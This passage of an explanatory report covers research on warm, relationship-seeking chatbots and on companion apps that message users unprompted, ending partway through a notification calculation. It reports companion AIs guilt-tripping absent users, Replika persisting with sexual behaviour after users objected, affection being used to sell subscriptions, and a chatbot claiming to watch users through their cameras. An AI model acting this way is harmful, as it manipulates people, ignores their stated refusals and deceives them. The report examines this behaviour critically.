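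Warmth made no detectable difference to how helpful people found the model. The warm models averaged 0.22 points higher, which is well within chance, and this gap didn't change reliably over the month. For an assistant that people judge by finished tasks, extra warmth therefore seems to make it more enjoyable at first but not more useful in their eyes. Perceived helpfulness could still fall for other reasons. In emotional conversations, it fell by 0.28 points per session relative to political ones. Emotional conversations also began with a small lead in likeability and engagingness, which faded.

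Memory had no effect on any of these ratings, although participants clearly noticed it. Those whose model had a memory gave an average score of 83.6 when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for the rest. A friendly manner can apparently be mistaken for memory, since among people whose model had none, those with a warm model rated its memory 13.2 points higher than those with a cold one did.

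Researchers had seen novelty wear off in social chatbots before. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis asked 118 people to have seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. They reported in 2021 that participants felt less drawn to it and disclosed less to it over time. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites a study in which people lost interest in a task after only two sessions with a chatbot partner, compared with a human one. The Mitsuku participants all used the same chatbot, so they could have lost interest because of its personality, its limited conversation or the chore of taking part. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people used the cold models on the same schedule as the warm ones and liked them more over time. Boredom with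 the routine therefore can't explain the decline for the warm models.

Relief from loneliness may fade in a similar way. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas co-wrote, describes a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each day's chat, but the improvement shrank slightly as the week went on. This decline may not reflect habituation, because participants' loneliness also fell over the week, leaving less for each chat to relieve.

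More recent studies suggest that a general assistant can remain appealing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with an assistant called OurAI. In the weeks before the persuasion began, participants came to rate the assistant more highly and trust it more, even relative to their trust in AI generally. This resembles the slow gain of Kirk and colleagues' cold models, but the experiment had no warmer version of OurAI for comparison.

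*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. A control group used no AI, while the other participants each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Ratings after the conversations, such as mood, stayed flat or fell slightly. But participants felt more understood as the weeks passed, and this feeling rose most steeply with the agreeable version, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues instead found that participants felt less understood by the model over time.

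The two teams may disagree because they varied different things. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the tone the same and changed how far the model sided with the user. Kirk and colleagues changed simulated emotion and self-disclosure, with agreement as a side effect. People may tire of a chatbot's displays of feeling sooner than they tire of being told they are right. This is only a guess, since the studies also differed in model, country and questions, but a company could test it easily.

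### The most appealing dose

Participants were most engaged and most attached at a warmth level of +0.5, where they also saw the AI most as a friend and most wanted AI companionship in future. At +1, they liked the model less and grew less attached to it than at +0.5.

Garbled replies are an unlikely reason, because the preliminary study found the model coherent at that strength. Kirk and colleagues compare the reaction to the "uncanny valley", the unease people can feel about a robot that looks almost human. A model that claims to have lived through something may also strike people as dishonest. The daily ratings didn't include trust, so the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

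Mainstream models were already moving towards the most appealing level of relationship-seeking. The researchers used the same test prompts to score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, most of them general models rather than companion products. Relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a steering strength of about +0.27, roughly halfway between the unsteered Llama and the most appealing setting.

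The dose curve resembles the Harvard results on farewells, where a desperate plea provoked a backlash but a polite teaser did not. User complaints may therefore lead a company to abandon the most cloying personality and settle on the one that creates the most attachment.

### Wanting it anyway

Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week," which was the trial's main measure of wanting. This feeling, which psychologists call separation distress, averaged 6.04 points higher for the warm models than for the cold ones. People with warm models also felt better understood by them (10.34 points higher) and said they relied on and confided in them slightly more. After four weeks, their stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future was 5.83 points higher than in the cold groups, adjusting for their initial answers. Conversations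 about emotional topics raised this likelihood by 7.50 points compared with political ones.

These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, but they persisted while the lead in enjoyment shrank. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with warmer models. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, Gausen (2025) described the pattern as people seeking AI companionship more while enjoying it less.

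The rise in sadness over time is weaker evidence than the gap between warm and cold models, because it came mainly from the last week. On the first three Fridays, participants had another conversation coming after the weekend, but the fourth Friday was the end. Some of the extra sadness may have come from that change rather than from a bond that grew over the month. The comparison between warm and cold models avoids this problem because everyone faced the same ending.

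To supplement these self-reports, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and that they could either talk to the AI one last time or end the study at once. The wage was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent still said goodbye, and they averaged 65.6 on separation distress, against 35.9 for those who left at once.

Yet overall, participants did not say goodbye to warm models more often than to cold ones. They did so most often with the moderately warm models, but also often with the coldest. After saying goodbye, 15.8% of participants felt worse about the coldest model, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for models at the other strengths. Some people could have said goodbye out of politeness, which also kept people talking in the Harvard experiment.

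The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so this difference could partly reflect who joined which one. People in the month-long trial answered questions about future companionship at the end of their last session, while people in the single-session trial answered them after a month without the model. Warmth had no detectable effect on the single-session group's answers. A month of conversations may well have a more lasting effect than a single session, but that effect might also fade after a few weeks away from the model.

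The same doubt applies to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). In two of its experiments, people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, and the researchers warn that the shift may be a recency effect.

Researchers disagree about whether this is attachment in the psychological sense. A Harvard summary of De Freitas's work lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at losing them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to act independently. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that all four appear in companion use. A review of 12 studies, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, finds too little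 evidence to show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues' results fit the review better, since their participants reported mild sadness about losing a chatbot they had known for a month. Addiction also usually deepens as the dose rises, but these participants resisted the strongest dose of relationship-seeking behaviour.

### Four patterns of liking and wanting

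Because an average can hide large differences between people, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one for how much they liked the model from day to day and one for their separation distress from week to week. They then sorted participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanted the AI more over time | Wanted the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more over time** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
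| **Liked it less over time** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 45.2% were becoming more involved in the ordinary way, and the 18.1% were losing interest. The 13.8% enjoyed the model more without missing it more, which the researchers call healthy satiation. The 23.0% wanted the model more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as signals of dependency.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this group. The study sorted participants only by the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone who can't stop. The group is also smaller than chance would predict. Overall, 68.2% of participants wanted the AI more and 41.1% liked it less. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would show both, but only 23.0% did. For most people, liking and wanting still tended to rise and fall together.

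The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The share of people in the dependency group was about 4.3 percentage points higher with warm models than with cold ones. Medical researchers often convert such a gap into a "number needed to harm" by dividing one by the difference in risk, which here gives about 23. If 23 people used a warm model for a month and another 23 used a cold one, the warm group would contain on average one extra person who wanted the AI more while liking it less. Some of the other 22 would also be affected in some way, and nobody could tell which person was the extra one.

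The result for warmth alone passed the researchers' statistical test, though not by a wide margin (one-sided p = 0.025). The result was stronger for warmth combined with emotional topics, the condition closest to an actual companion app. For every 11 people exposed to this combination, one more showed the pattern than among people who debated policy with a cold model.

### No measurable gain in health

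A persistent desire for a companion would be easier to defend if the companion helped people. Warm models lifted participants' mood straight after a conversation by 2.53 points more than cold ones, but this effect also shrank over the month. Before and after the trial, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health.

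Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a sizeable average benefit or harm over the month unlikely. They don't exclude a larger effect on a few vulnerable people, or on people who use a companion for hours a day. Other studies of well-being have reached conflicting results.

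Discussing emotional matters rather than debating policy left people with slightly lower emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session trial, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations deprived people of a possible benefit but did not directly harm them. This interpretation again depends on comparing two trials, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

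### Why first impressions overrate warmth

Developers commonly improve a chatbot by showing people alternative replies, asking which is better and training the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. The raters usually judge a short exchange with a model they have no history with. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth was most appealing at that stage. A developer who relied on first-day ratings would see an 11-point advantage for warmth, but by the twentieth session that advantage had fallen to 4 points.

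Ibrahim and colleagues tested such a choice by having 500 people try three unlabelled versions of a model for three conversational turns each, then asking which one they would most want to keep talking to. A majority (54.6%) chose the agreeable version. People who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion rated a new one over four weeks. Their first-week ratings were often the closest to the ratings they had given their own companion, and later ratings moved further away. Some of the feedback a developer gets in a new user's first week may therefore reflect the user's opinion of a competitor's product.

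Longer trials would correct some of this error, but only if developers measured the right outcome. Ratings after a month would still favour a moderately warm model, though by a smaller margin. Return visits would be a riskier target because they partly reflect wanting, which persisted in this trial as enjoyment declined. Training a model to maximise them could therefore select for the pattern that Kirk and colleagues warn about.

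### Who would have left?

Of the participants who had at least one conversation, 91.2% were still taking part on the last day. This mostly shows that people finish paid work, though it would be a remarkable retention rate for a companion app. The sessions were scheduled, and each participant could miss only one a week, so the trial can't show who would have stopped using the model if they had been free to choose. The 18.1% who both liked and wanted it less might have quit in the first week. The 23.0% in the dependency group might have come back every night, or they might have felt a little sad and forgotten about it within a few days.

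Each week, participants also discussed whether they were willing to continue the study, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

Studies of people who use companions by choice give some idea of how use develops without a schedule. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice, and 439 people answered the second survey. Those who had talked to chatbots more intensively at the start tended to be more involved with them at the follow-up. That fits the idea that use strengthens the habit, but heavy users may also have had stronger reasons to use a companion all along. People who had stopped using chatbots also had less reason to respond, so the second survey may have missed many of them.

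People sometimes stop using a companion AI without being disappointed in it. People interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) described companion use that grew more intense, settled into occasional contact or ended once it had served its purpose. One used their companion less often but still felt bonded to it, and compared it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer". A company would record this person as a user it was losing.

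A month of short conversations may also be too little time for a relationship to form. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes research published in 2022 in which new Replika users developed relationships with it gradually over 12 weeks, as people do with one another. Some signs of a bond can appear sooner. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes a month-long study, reported by Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard in 2005, in which an animated exercise adviser's attempts to build a relationship affected how much people liked it, trusted it and were willing to continue with it. The study combined a task with a relationship, as many people's use of ChatGPT now does.

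The largest difference from a commercial companion is that the steered model never contacted anyone between sessions. Some of the companions that Chen and Hiniker studied escalated the relationship unprompted. Kirk and colleagues measured the effects of a warm personality without that pressure, so their results isolate those effects better but are probably less representative of daily life. People who miss a companion while enjoying it less might be especially easy to bring back with a weekend message, or especially quick to resent one.

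## Companions that send the first message

Many commercial companions write to their users between conversations. Julia Naftulin, a health reporter at Insider, tried a companion from EVA AI and named it Charlie. She enjoyed the early conversations, but notifications kept arriving when she was busy. Al-Sibai, in *Woman Creates AI Boyfriend, Finds It Clingy and Irritating*, quotes her as saying that Charlie was "practically begging me for attention". Before a family reunion, she told Charlie she would be busy, but the app still sent "Alert, you're neglecting me!" Another notification claimed that Charlie existed only because she wrote back. Naftulin rolled her eyes and deleted the messages. Later she turned the notifications off, and that ended the relationship.

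This is one journalist's experience, and she would have had less reason to write about a dull companion. But she was still reading the messages and disliked them, so habituation doesn't explain why she muted the app. She had also told the companion the one fact it needed to leave her alone, so its complaint about neglect made it seem forgetful or cynical. Muting the app was enough to escape the messages without deleting it, and the company lost its easiest way of asking her back.

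### What the apps send

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) records what five popular companion apps do when a user goes away. In November 2025 the team, based mainly at Trinity College Dublin, installed Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky on newly reset Android phones and used each one according to a script. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, then reopened it and sent a message.

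All five apps used some form of what game researchers call "playing by appointment", which gives people a reason to return on a schedule. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Apps without a daily reward nudged users to return in other ways, such as a notification or a character's worry about their absence. Replika also kept a "diary" of what the character had supposedly done and thought while the user was away. Diary entries are less intrusive than notifications because users find them only after opening the app, but some entries seemed to steer users towards revealing more about themselves.

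Linky was the most aggressive, sending large volumes of unsolicited messages, some of them sexually explicit, and promoting this content through push notifications. The app also lets human users message each other, and the researchers could not always tell whether a message came from a person or an AI character. Such messages are harder to ignore because the sender may be a real person.

How often a typical user receives these messages is harder to establish. Rauh and colleagues give no daily count for each app, and two short absences from a new account can't show what happens after a month of silence. They did not test Character.AI, and there seems to be no comparable audit of its notifications. *When Love-Bombing Is a Feature, Not a Red Flag*, by the advocacy group EndTAB, lists notifications such as "Are you ignoring me? Did I do something wrong?" but doesn't name the apps or explain how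 the examples were collected. The examples therefore show the style of these messages but not how common such messages are.

iPhones and Android phones let users block notifications from any app, and recent versions of both systems make a new app ask permission before it sends any. The permission requirement probably explains why Linky and Paradot offered in-app currency to users who enabled notifications. Those users may have wanted only the currency, so their permission is weak evidence that they want the messages. Unless an app lets users block each kind of message separately, someone who likes a morning greeting but hates being told off for a day's absence must accept both or neither.

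### Meta's limits on unanswered messages

Meta tested a more restrained version. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that was helping Meta train chatbots to message users unprompted. The guidelines said the work, known as Project Omni, should provide value for users and "help to improve re-engagement and user retention", according to Stuff (2025). Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* explains that the chatbots came from AI Studio, a Meta tool that lets anyone build a character without writing code. Their messages could refer to earlier conversations.

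Meta confirmed the test and said a chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could then send one follow-up and had to stop if the person didn't answer, The Decoder reports. DIGITIMES gives the threshold as more than five interactions.

The five-message minimum stops a chatbot from contacting strangers or people who opened a chat by mistake and typed "hi". The minimum is low, because a person can send five messages in two minutes while deciding that they don't like the character. The 14-day window stops a chatbot from reviving a conversation that ended months ago.

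The ban on a second message after silence is the most important limit because it counts a lack of reply as an answer. It stops a chatbot from following a friendly question with a complaint about being ignored. Under this rule, EVA AI could have sent Naftulin one message during her family reunion, but not a second after she left the first unanswered.

The limits leave gaps. They appear to apply to each chatbot separately, so someone who tried ten characters in a fortnight might hear from all ten. Any reply lets the chatbot continue the conversation, even if the user answered only out of politeness, as many participants did in the Harvard farewell experiment. Capping the number of messages also doesn't stop any one of them from being manipulative. According to DIGITIMES, Meta had reviewers check that messages suited the character and the conversation and avoided sensitive topics, but a manipulative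 plea can suit a character who is meant to be needy.

Meta has a financial reason to want replies. Conversations keep people on platforms that earn money from advertising, as heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* points out. In October 2025 Meta took its first large step towards making AI chats part of its advertising business, according to Fortune (2025). A reply to a check-in could then be valuable to Meta for both the time the user spends and the information they reveal.

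A working block button is more useful to an annoyed user than a company's promise to send only one message. Meta had already learned that people want a way to refuse contact when it ran 28 AI characters of its own, which chatted with users and posted images to attract interaction. Some users were unable to block them, which Meta attributed to a bug, and the company shut the characters down in early 2025 after a controversy.

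Meta has published no results from its test of the feature, and it does not appear to have announced a general launch or a cancellation. Muse, the personal agent it launched in 2026, is a separate product.

### A pendant that comments on the day

Friend, a pendant worn on a cord around the neck, can comment on what happens to its wearer as well as on what the wearer tells it. According to Dezeen, its founder, Avi Schiffmann, had been working on an AI productivity device but became disillusioned with productivity as a goal and felt lonely on a business trip to Tokyo. He opened pre-orders for Friend in July 2024. The pendant is a plastic disc just under two inches across with a single microphone. According to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026), it listens continuously and uses Google's Gemini models to generate comments, which reach the wearer's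 iPhone as texts and notifications.

Friend's pendant sent frequent messages because Schiffmann thought a friend should. Advertising revenue can't explain the interruptions. Buyers of the first version paid $129 once, and Schiffmann said it cost him "an unfathomable amount of money" when people used it, according to *People destroyed the ‘friend.com’ AI necklace ads with graffiti* (Roytburg, 2025). A quieter pendant would have saved the company money in the short run.

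The public learned about Friend mainly through its advertising. In autumn 2025 the company spent about $1 million on 11,000 advertisements in the New York subway, with slogans such as "I'll never bail on dinner plans." Within days people had covered many of them in graffiti, including "Surveillance capitalism" and "AI doesn't care if you live or die." Schiffmann called the response "artistically validating" and said he had left white space in the posters to invite it.

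The graffiti shows that some New Yorkers disliked the idea of an AI friend, or at least the ads for it all over their subway. The company had shipped only about 1,000 pendants, so hardly anyone who wrote on a poster could have worn one, and the graffiti is not evidence of how people respond to the pendant's messages.

Reviewers provide better evidence on the interruptions. In *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about*, Roytburg (2025) describes two weeks with a pendant she named Amber. When she was quiet, it texted, "Still silent over there, Eva? Everything alright?" When she was somewhere loud, it also asked whether everything was okay. While she was talking to a friend about the friend's job, the pendant mistook the job for hers and asked how she coped with her manager.

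The pendant's worst failure came in a situation Schiffmann had used to promote it. A year earlier, he had told Roytburg that someone whose girlfriend had just broken up with them would pay any amount to talk to a friend who had been there and heard it. Roytburg was wearing the pendant when her partner broke up with her by phone. Afterwards she found three texts from it, one of which said it was getting "so many wild fragments". When she asked it for advice, it asked her to explain what had happened, and she put it in her bag.

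This was mainly a failure of competence. The pendant was supposed to understand the wearer's life without being told about it, but its unprompted messages kept showing how little it understood. In a chatbot that waits for a question, the same weakness can go unnoticed until the user asks something. Better microphones and models would help, but her former partner might still have objected to being overheard.

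According to Futurism, the first Friend units were moody by design because Schiffmann thought moodiness made an AI more engaging. Two Wired reporters disliked theirs enough to title their review "I Hate My Friend". After complaints, Schiffmann made the personality milder, or "lobotomized" it, as he put it. Roytburg tested the milder version and said she would have preferred the rude one, which at least had some character. The change toned down the insults but did not reduce the number of interruptions.

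### How many people use Friend

By October 2025 Friend had sold about 3,000 pendants and earned about $348,000, roughly a third of what the subway campaign cost. In late September, Schiffmann told investors that 434 people had activated a pendant, which meant only that they had sent it a single message, according to Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup ‘Friend’ Pivots to Website*.

The company then offered a free chatbot on its website, which Schiffmann said had 200,000 users. The threshold for counting someone as a user was equally low. When someone objected that they had only typed "Hi" and were not a user, Schiffmann replied that they had created a friend and made a memory. He also told Fortune that the median pendant user sent 238 messages a day. He didn't say whether that median covered everyone who bought a pendant, which would be remarkable, or left out people who had stopped using it.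 None of these numbers measures how many people kept using the products.

Friend released a second version of its pendant on 30 July 2026 for $249, with a speaker that lets it talk aloud. The company assigns each pendant a voice and personality at random, and the owner can't change either. It has also promised never to send an update meant to "fundamentally change who they have become". Wright (2026), in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*, calls this promise deeply strange. It may comfort owners who are attached to their pendant, but it leaves the company less room for corrections like the one it made after the first complaints.

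*Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* (Popa, 2026) reports that the pendant forgets conversations after 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month. For the first time, the company therefore earns more if owners stay attached. Speech also makes a bad interruption worse for the wearer, because everyone nearby can hear it, while a text about somebody else's manager can wait on a phone. We don't know whether buyers mind, because Friend does not appear to have released newer sales figures, and The Gadgeteer's report on the relaunch relied on those from the previous autumn.

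### When the user has already said no

Some Replika users described intrusions much worse than an unwanted check-in. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi began with 154,315 English-language reviews of the app posted on the Google Play store between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Two people read these and rejected 240 as errors, leaving 800.

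Most of the reviews describe behaviour during conversations rather than messages sent between them, but they show how a companion that keeps taking the initiative affects users' trust. In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users said the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour, often after they had objected. In 85 (10.6%), the app's controls had failed. Users had voted replies down, typed "stop" or chosen a non-romantic relationship, to no effect. One had selected the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but the chatbot still flirted.

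This failure damages trust more than an ordinary mistake because the user has stated a preference and the product has offered a setting to respect it. Some of these users had paid for the setting, and its failure gave them good reason to doubt the company's other promises, including those about privacy. A few reviewers thought the chatbot was watching them through their camera because it had said so. The researchers think it probably made this up, but users can't easily check.

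In 93 reviews (11.6%), users complained that the chatbot began a romantic or sexual exchange and then offered them a subscription. Only six messages after meeting the chatbot, one reviewer received a prompt to view blurred lingerie pictures because the AI "missed me". The reviewer found this absurd and recognised the affection as a sales tactic, as the theory of persuasion knowledge would predict. Others called the app a scam or compared the chatbot to a prostitute. Twenty-four reviewers said the sexual behaviour had undermined the support they otherwise received from Replika.

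These reviews can't show what share of users experienced harassment. The 800 make up 2.3% of the negative reviews in the sample, but most users never write a review, and those who do are often unusually pleased or angry. The selection could also have missed cases. The researchers dropped reviews longer than 68 tokens (about 50 words), which may have contained the most detailed complaints. Apart from a test sample of 500, nobody checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 had not selected.

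Changes over time are more informative, though still only suggestive. The monthly share of reviews complaining of harassment never exceeded 2.97%. It peaked around December 2022, shortly after Replika's characters became able to send erotic selfies, and fell sharply after the company restricted sexual content in early 2023. Press coverage could have prompted some of the complaints, but the timing suggests that the company's design choices contributed substantially to them. Users who had wanted erotic role-play disliked the restriction, which is a reason to let people choose and then honour their choice.

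The problem persists in companion apps. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers and describes both unwanted drift into romantic or sexual roles and support that users valued. It recommends letting users pause, reset or end the relationship, and inspect and correct what the companion remembers.

### The messages people welcome

Some people like hearing from a companion first. Roytburg enjoyed a few of her pendant's messages. At a comedy show it remarked on the comedian's "good crowdwork", and when she rushed between appointments it texted, "Sounds like a quick turnaround to another meeting! Good luck!" These messages fit what was happening and didn't need a reply. Most of the messages she disliked were questions that left her having to reassure the pendant. Tom's Guide's *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day*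 also says that some people might find "quiet comfort" in the pendant, although the pendant was sometimes snarky or misread the moment.

Questions can help too. One man in Chen and Hiniker's interviews told his companion that he felt a bit down. It encouraged him to describe his feelings, and he said its words made him feel better. The companion then asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief" and offered to keep talking for as long as he liked, which prolonged a conversation that had reached a natural end. A companion that writes first needs some way to recognise that point. Under Meta's rule, the only sign is that the user stops replying.

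Reminders that support a goal the user has chosen are easier to defend. Someone who wants to walk every evening might ask a companion to write at six. The user has agreed to this message in advance, so it is not a solicitation in the sense used here. It can also succeed without a reply if the user reads it and goes for a walk, though a company that counts only replies would record this as a failure. The reminder becomes a solicitation if the companion adds that it has been lonely all day, or keeps writing after the user has given up walking.

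No company is known to have published retention or opt-out data for unprompted companion messages, so outsiders can't tell how many users mute them or whether people who receive them stay longer than people who don't. Measuring their effect on retention would take a long randomised comparison, like Facebook's year-long test of sending fewer notifications.

A short test could easily understate how many users will mute a companion app. Suppose a company sends 1,000 users a check-in every evening. On the first evening, 50 return to the app and 10 mute it, so the check-in looks worthwhile. But if 1% of the remaining recipients mute the app each evening, about 260 of the original 1,000 will have muted it after 30 days. Those users will miss any later message they might have wanted, such as a reminder to go for a walk.

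## Facebook's year-long test of fewer notifications

The clearest public measurement of the long-term effects of repeated solicitation comes from Facebook, which sent one group far fewer notifications than another and measured the results for a year. Facebook is not a companion app, though. Its notifications mostly report what other people have done, such as a friend's comment, and users don't mistake them for affection from the app.

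People inside Facebook already suspected that it was sending too many notifications. A 2018 internal presentation proposed cutting them to curb problematic use, according to the Washington State Attorney General's description of a complaint by US states against Meta, Facebook's owner. The Daily Beast's *Meta failed to ban millions of kids accounts and harvested their data* quotes a 2020 email in which Alex Schultz, then vice president of analytics, wrote that "we have abused the notifications channel as a company". The states chose this evidence to win a lawsuit, but it suggests that the worry came before the published result.

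### Use fell, then recovered

Facebook sent the test group only a few, highly relevant notifications, such as those it predicted users would rate 5 out of 5 in a survey. At first, the test group used Facebook less than the control group. But the analysts suspected that people who were happier with their notifications would eventually use the app more, so they let the test run.

The analysts described the outcome in a 2022 post, *Notifications: why less is more*. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog entry that quotes their conclusion, shows that usage recovered "little by little" and was higher than the control group's after a year. The analysts thought that fewer disruptions led to more organic use, meaning visits that no notification had prompted. They also reported that users were more satisfied. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper summarising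 a workshop on long-term experiments with specialists from 15 online platforms, cites the same reversal for time spent on Facebook.

In their conclusion, the analysts reported an initial loss and an eventual gain, but not how large either was. Their wording would fit a gain of 0.1% or 10%. They also didn't say how many people were in the test, how many notifications each group received, or how many people muted the app. The number who muted it would have helped to show why use recovered.

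The test changed both the number of notifications and their average relevance, so it can't show which mattered more. A third group that received equally few notifications, chosen at random, would have helped separate the two effects.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Instagram, which Meta also owns, found a way to identify some unnecessary notifications. Its daily digest notifies users that people they follow have posted stories. Instagram used to predict how likely each user was to click on the digest and did not send it if the chance was too low. This raised the click rate, but many of the digests went to very active users who would have seen the stories anyway.

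In 2022 Meta described a method that instead estimates how much a notification changes behaviour. For each user, the incremental value is

u = P(active if sent) − P(active if dropped)

where P is a probability. Suppose, as an illustration, that Ana clicks on 60% of her digests but opens Instagram nearly every day regardless. The digest raises her chance of being active from 96% to 97%, a gain of one percentage point. Ben clicks on only 10% of his, but the digest raises his chance from 12% to 20%, a gain of eight points. A click model favours Ana, while the incremental method favours Ben.

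Instagram couldn't observe how the same person would respond both with and without a given notification, so it randomly dropped half of the eligible notifications and trained a model on the difference in outcomes. It then sent only notifications with a high estimated value. Compared with the click model, this substantially reduced the number of notifications without reducing engagement. Meta again published no figures for either result.

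The method measures the effect of a single message, so it would mostly miss the slow recovery in Facebook's year-long test. Dropping one digest won't change how a user feels about notifications in general. The users whose behaviour a message changes most may also include people who are deliberately trying to spend less time with a companion, and a companion app that used this method would send them more messages.

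### How messages lose their effect

The decline usually starts with habituation. Duolingo, the language-learning app, analysed about 200 million practice reminders and found that a reminder was more persuasive if the learner had never seen it before.

Users also learn to expect less of each message. Someone who has opened twenty notifications and found nothing useful has good reason to skip the next one, even if it is worded differently. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this kind of learning with advertisements. Two groups of users saw different ads, usually for about three months, and then both saw the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what users had learned from the earlier ads.

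Users became less willing to click on any ad after seeing poor ones, and more willing after seeing good ones. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The result concerns ads rather than notifications, but it shows that low-quality messages can make people less likely to respond to better ones later.

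Frequent false alarms can be dangerous in medicine. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts and similar warnings, according to research cited in *Project Hermes* (2026), a paper on health monitoring. Most of those decisions may be sensible individually, but a clinician who expects another false alarm can miss an alert that matters.

People often mute an app when its notifications annoy them. In *Make yourself comfortable* (2025), a study that sent smartwatch prompts about heat and noise, at least half of the participants found the messages annoying to some degree, and the annoyance grew as the study went on. Muting an app takes a few taps and saves the user the small effort of ignoring each message. The app then stays muted until the user unmutes it, which few people have a reason to do because they no longer see what they are missing.

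When a user mutes notifications, the company also loses the channel for useful messages. *Push Notifications*, a review of industry practice, describes this loss as permanent. Inside a large company, each team can count the clicks its own notifications bring in, while the harm from a mute is spread across all teams, so each team has a reason to send slightly too many.

### Reminders that recover

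Duolingo built its findings on novelty into a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns which work best. A standard bandit would find the best reminder and send it every day, even as users tired of it. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) sets out a general alternative, in which an option's reward depends on how long ago it was last used.

Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described Duolingo's version in 2020. Duolingo has released the data behind it, which record whether each learner responded within two hours of a reminder. The algorithm first gives every reminder a base score by comparing its results with those of other reminders sent to similar learners. It then subtracts a penalty if this learner has seen the reminder recently:

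adjusted score = s − γ × 0.5^(d/h)

Here s is the base score, d is the number of days since the learner last saw the reminder, γ (gamma) is the full penalty, and h is the penalty's half-life. If h were 15 days, half the penalty would remain after 15 days and a quarter after 30. Duolingo borrowed the curve from its model of how learners forget words. The algorithm then picks a reminder partly at random, favouring those with high adjusted scores.

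In a live test, the algorithm raised daily active users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2% compared with Duolingo's existing system. These are useful gains from changing only which sentence people receive. But the penalty represents fatigue with a particular reminder, not with Duolingo. The algorithm selects a reminder to send every day, so it cannot detect whether daily reminders are too frequent.

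Instagram has since applied a broader penalty. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes how the system multiplies a notification's relevance score by a factor below one for each way in which it resembles recent ones, such as featuring the same friend or the same type of post. If the factors were 0.6 for the same friend and 0.5 for the same type of post, a notification that repeated both would keep 30% of its score. Meta says this significantly cut the daily number of notifications and raised the click rate. Dropping the weakest notifications would raise the click rate anyway, so the increase doesn't prove that people came to like notifications more.

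### One message a day or five

An example with invented numbers shows how muting can reverse the result of a test. Suppose users open 10% of the messages they receive. Under Plan A, a company sends one message a day, and each has a 0.5% chance of making the user mute the app. Under Plan B, it sends five a day, and each has a 1% chance, because people lose patience faster when messages come more often.

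A message reaches the user only if none of the earlier ones led to a mute. If m is the chance of a mute per message, the first message arrives for certain, the second with probability 1 − m, the third with probability (1 − m)², and so on. The expected number of opens from N messages is therefore

0.10 × [1 + (1 − m) + (1 − m)² + … + (1 − m)^(N−1)] = 0.10 × [1 − (1 − m)^N] / m

After 14 days, Plan A has sent up to 14 messages and Plan B up to 70:

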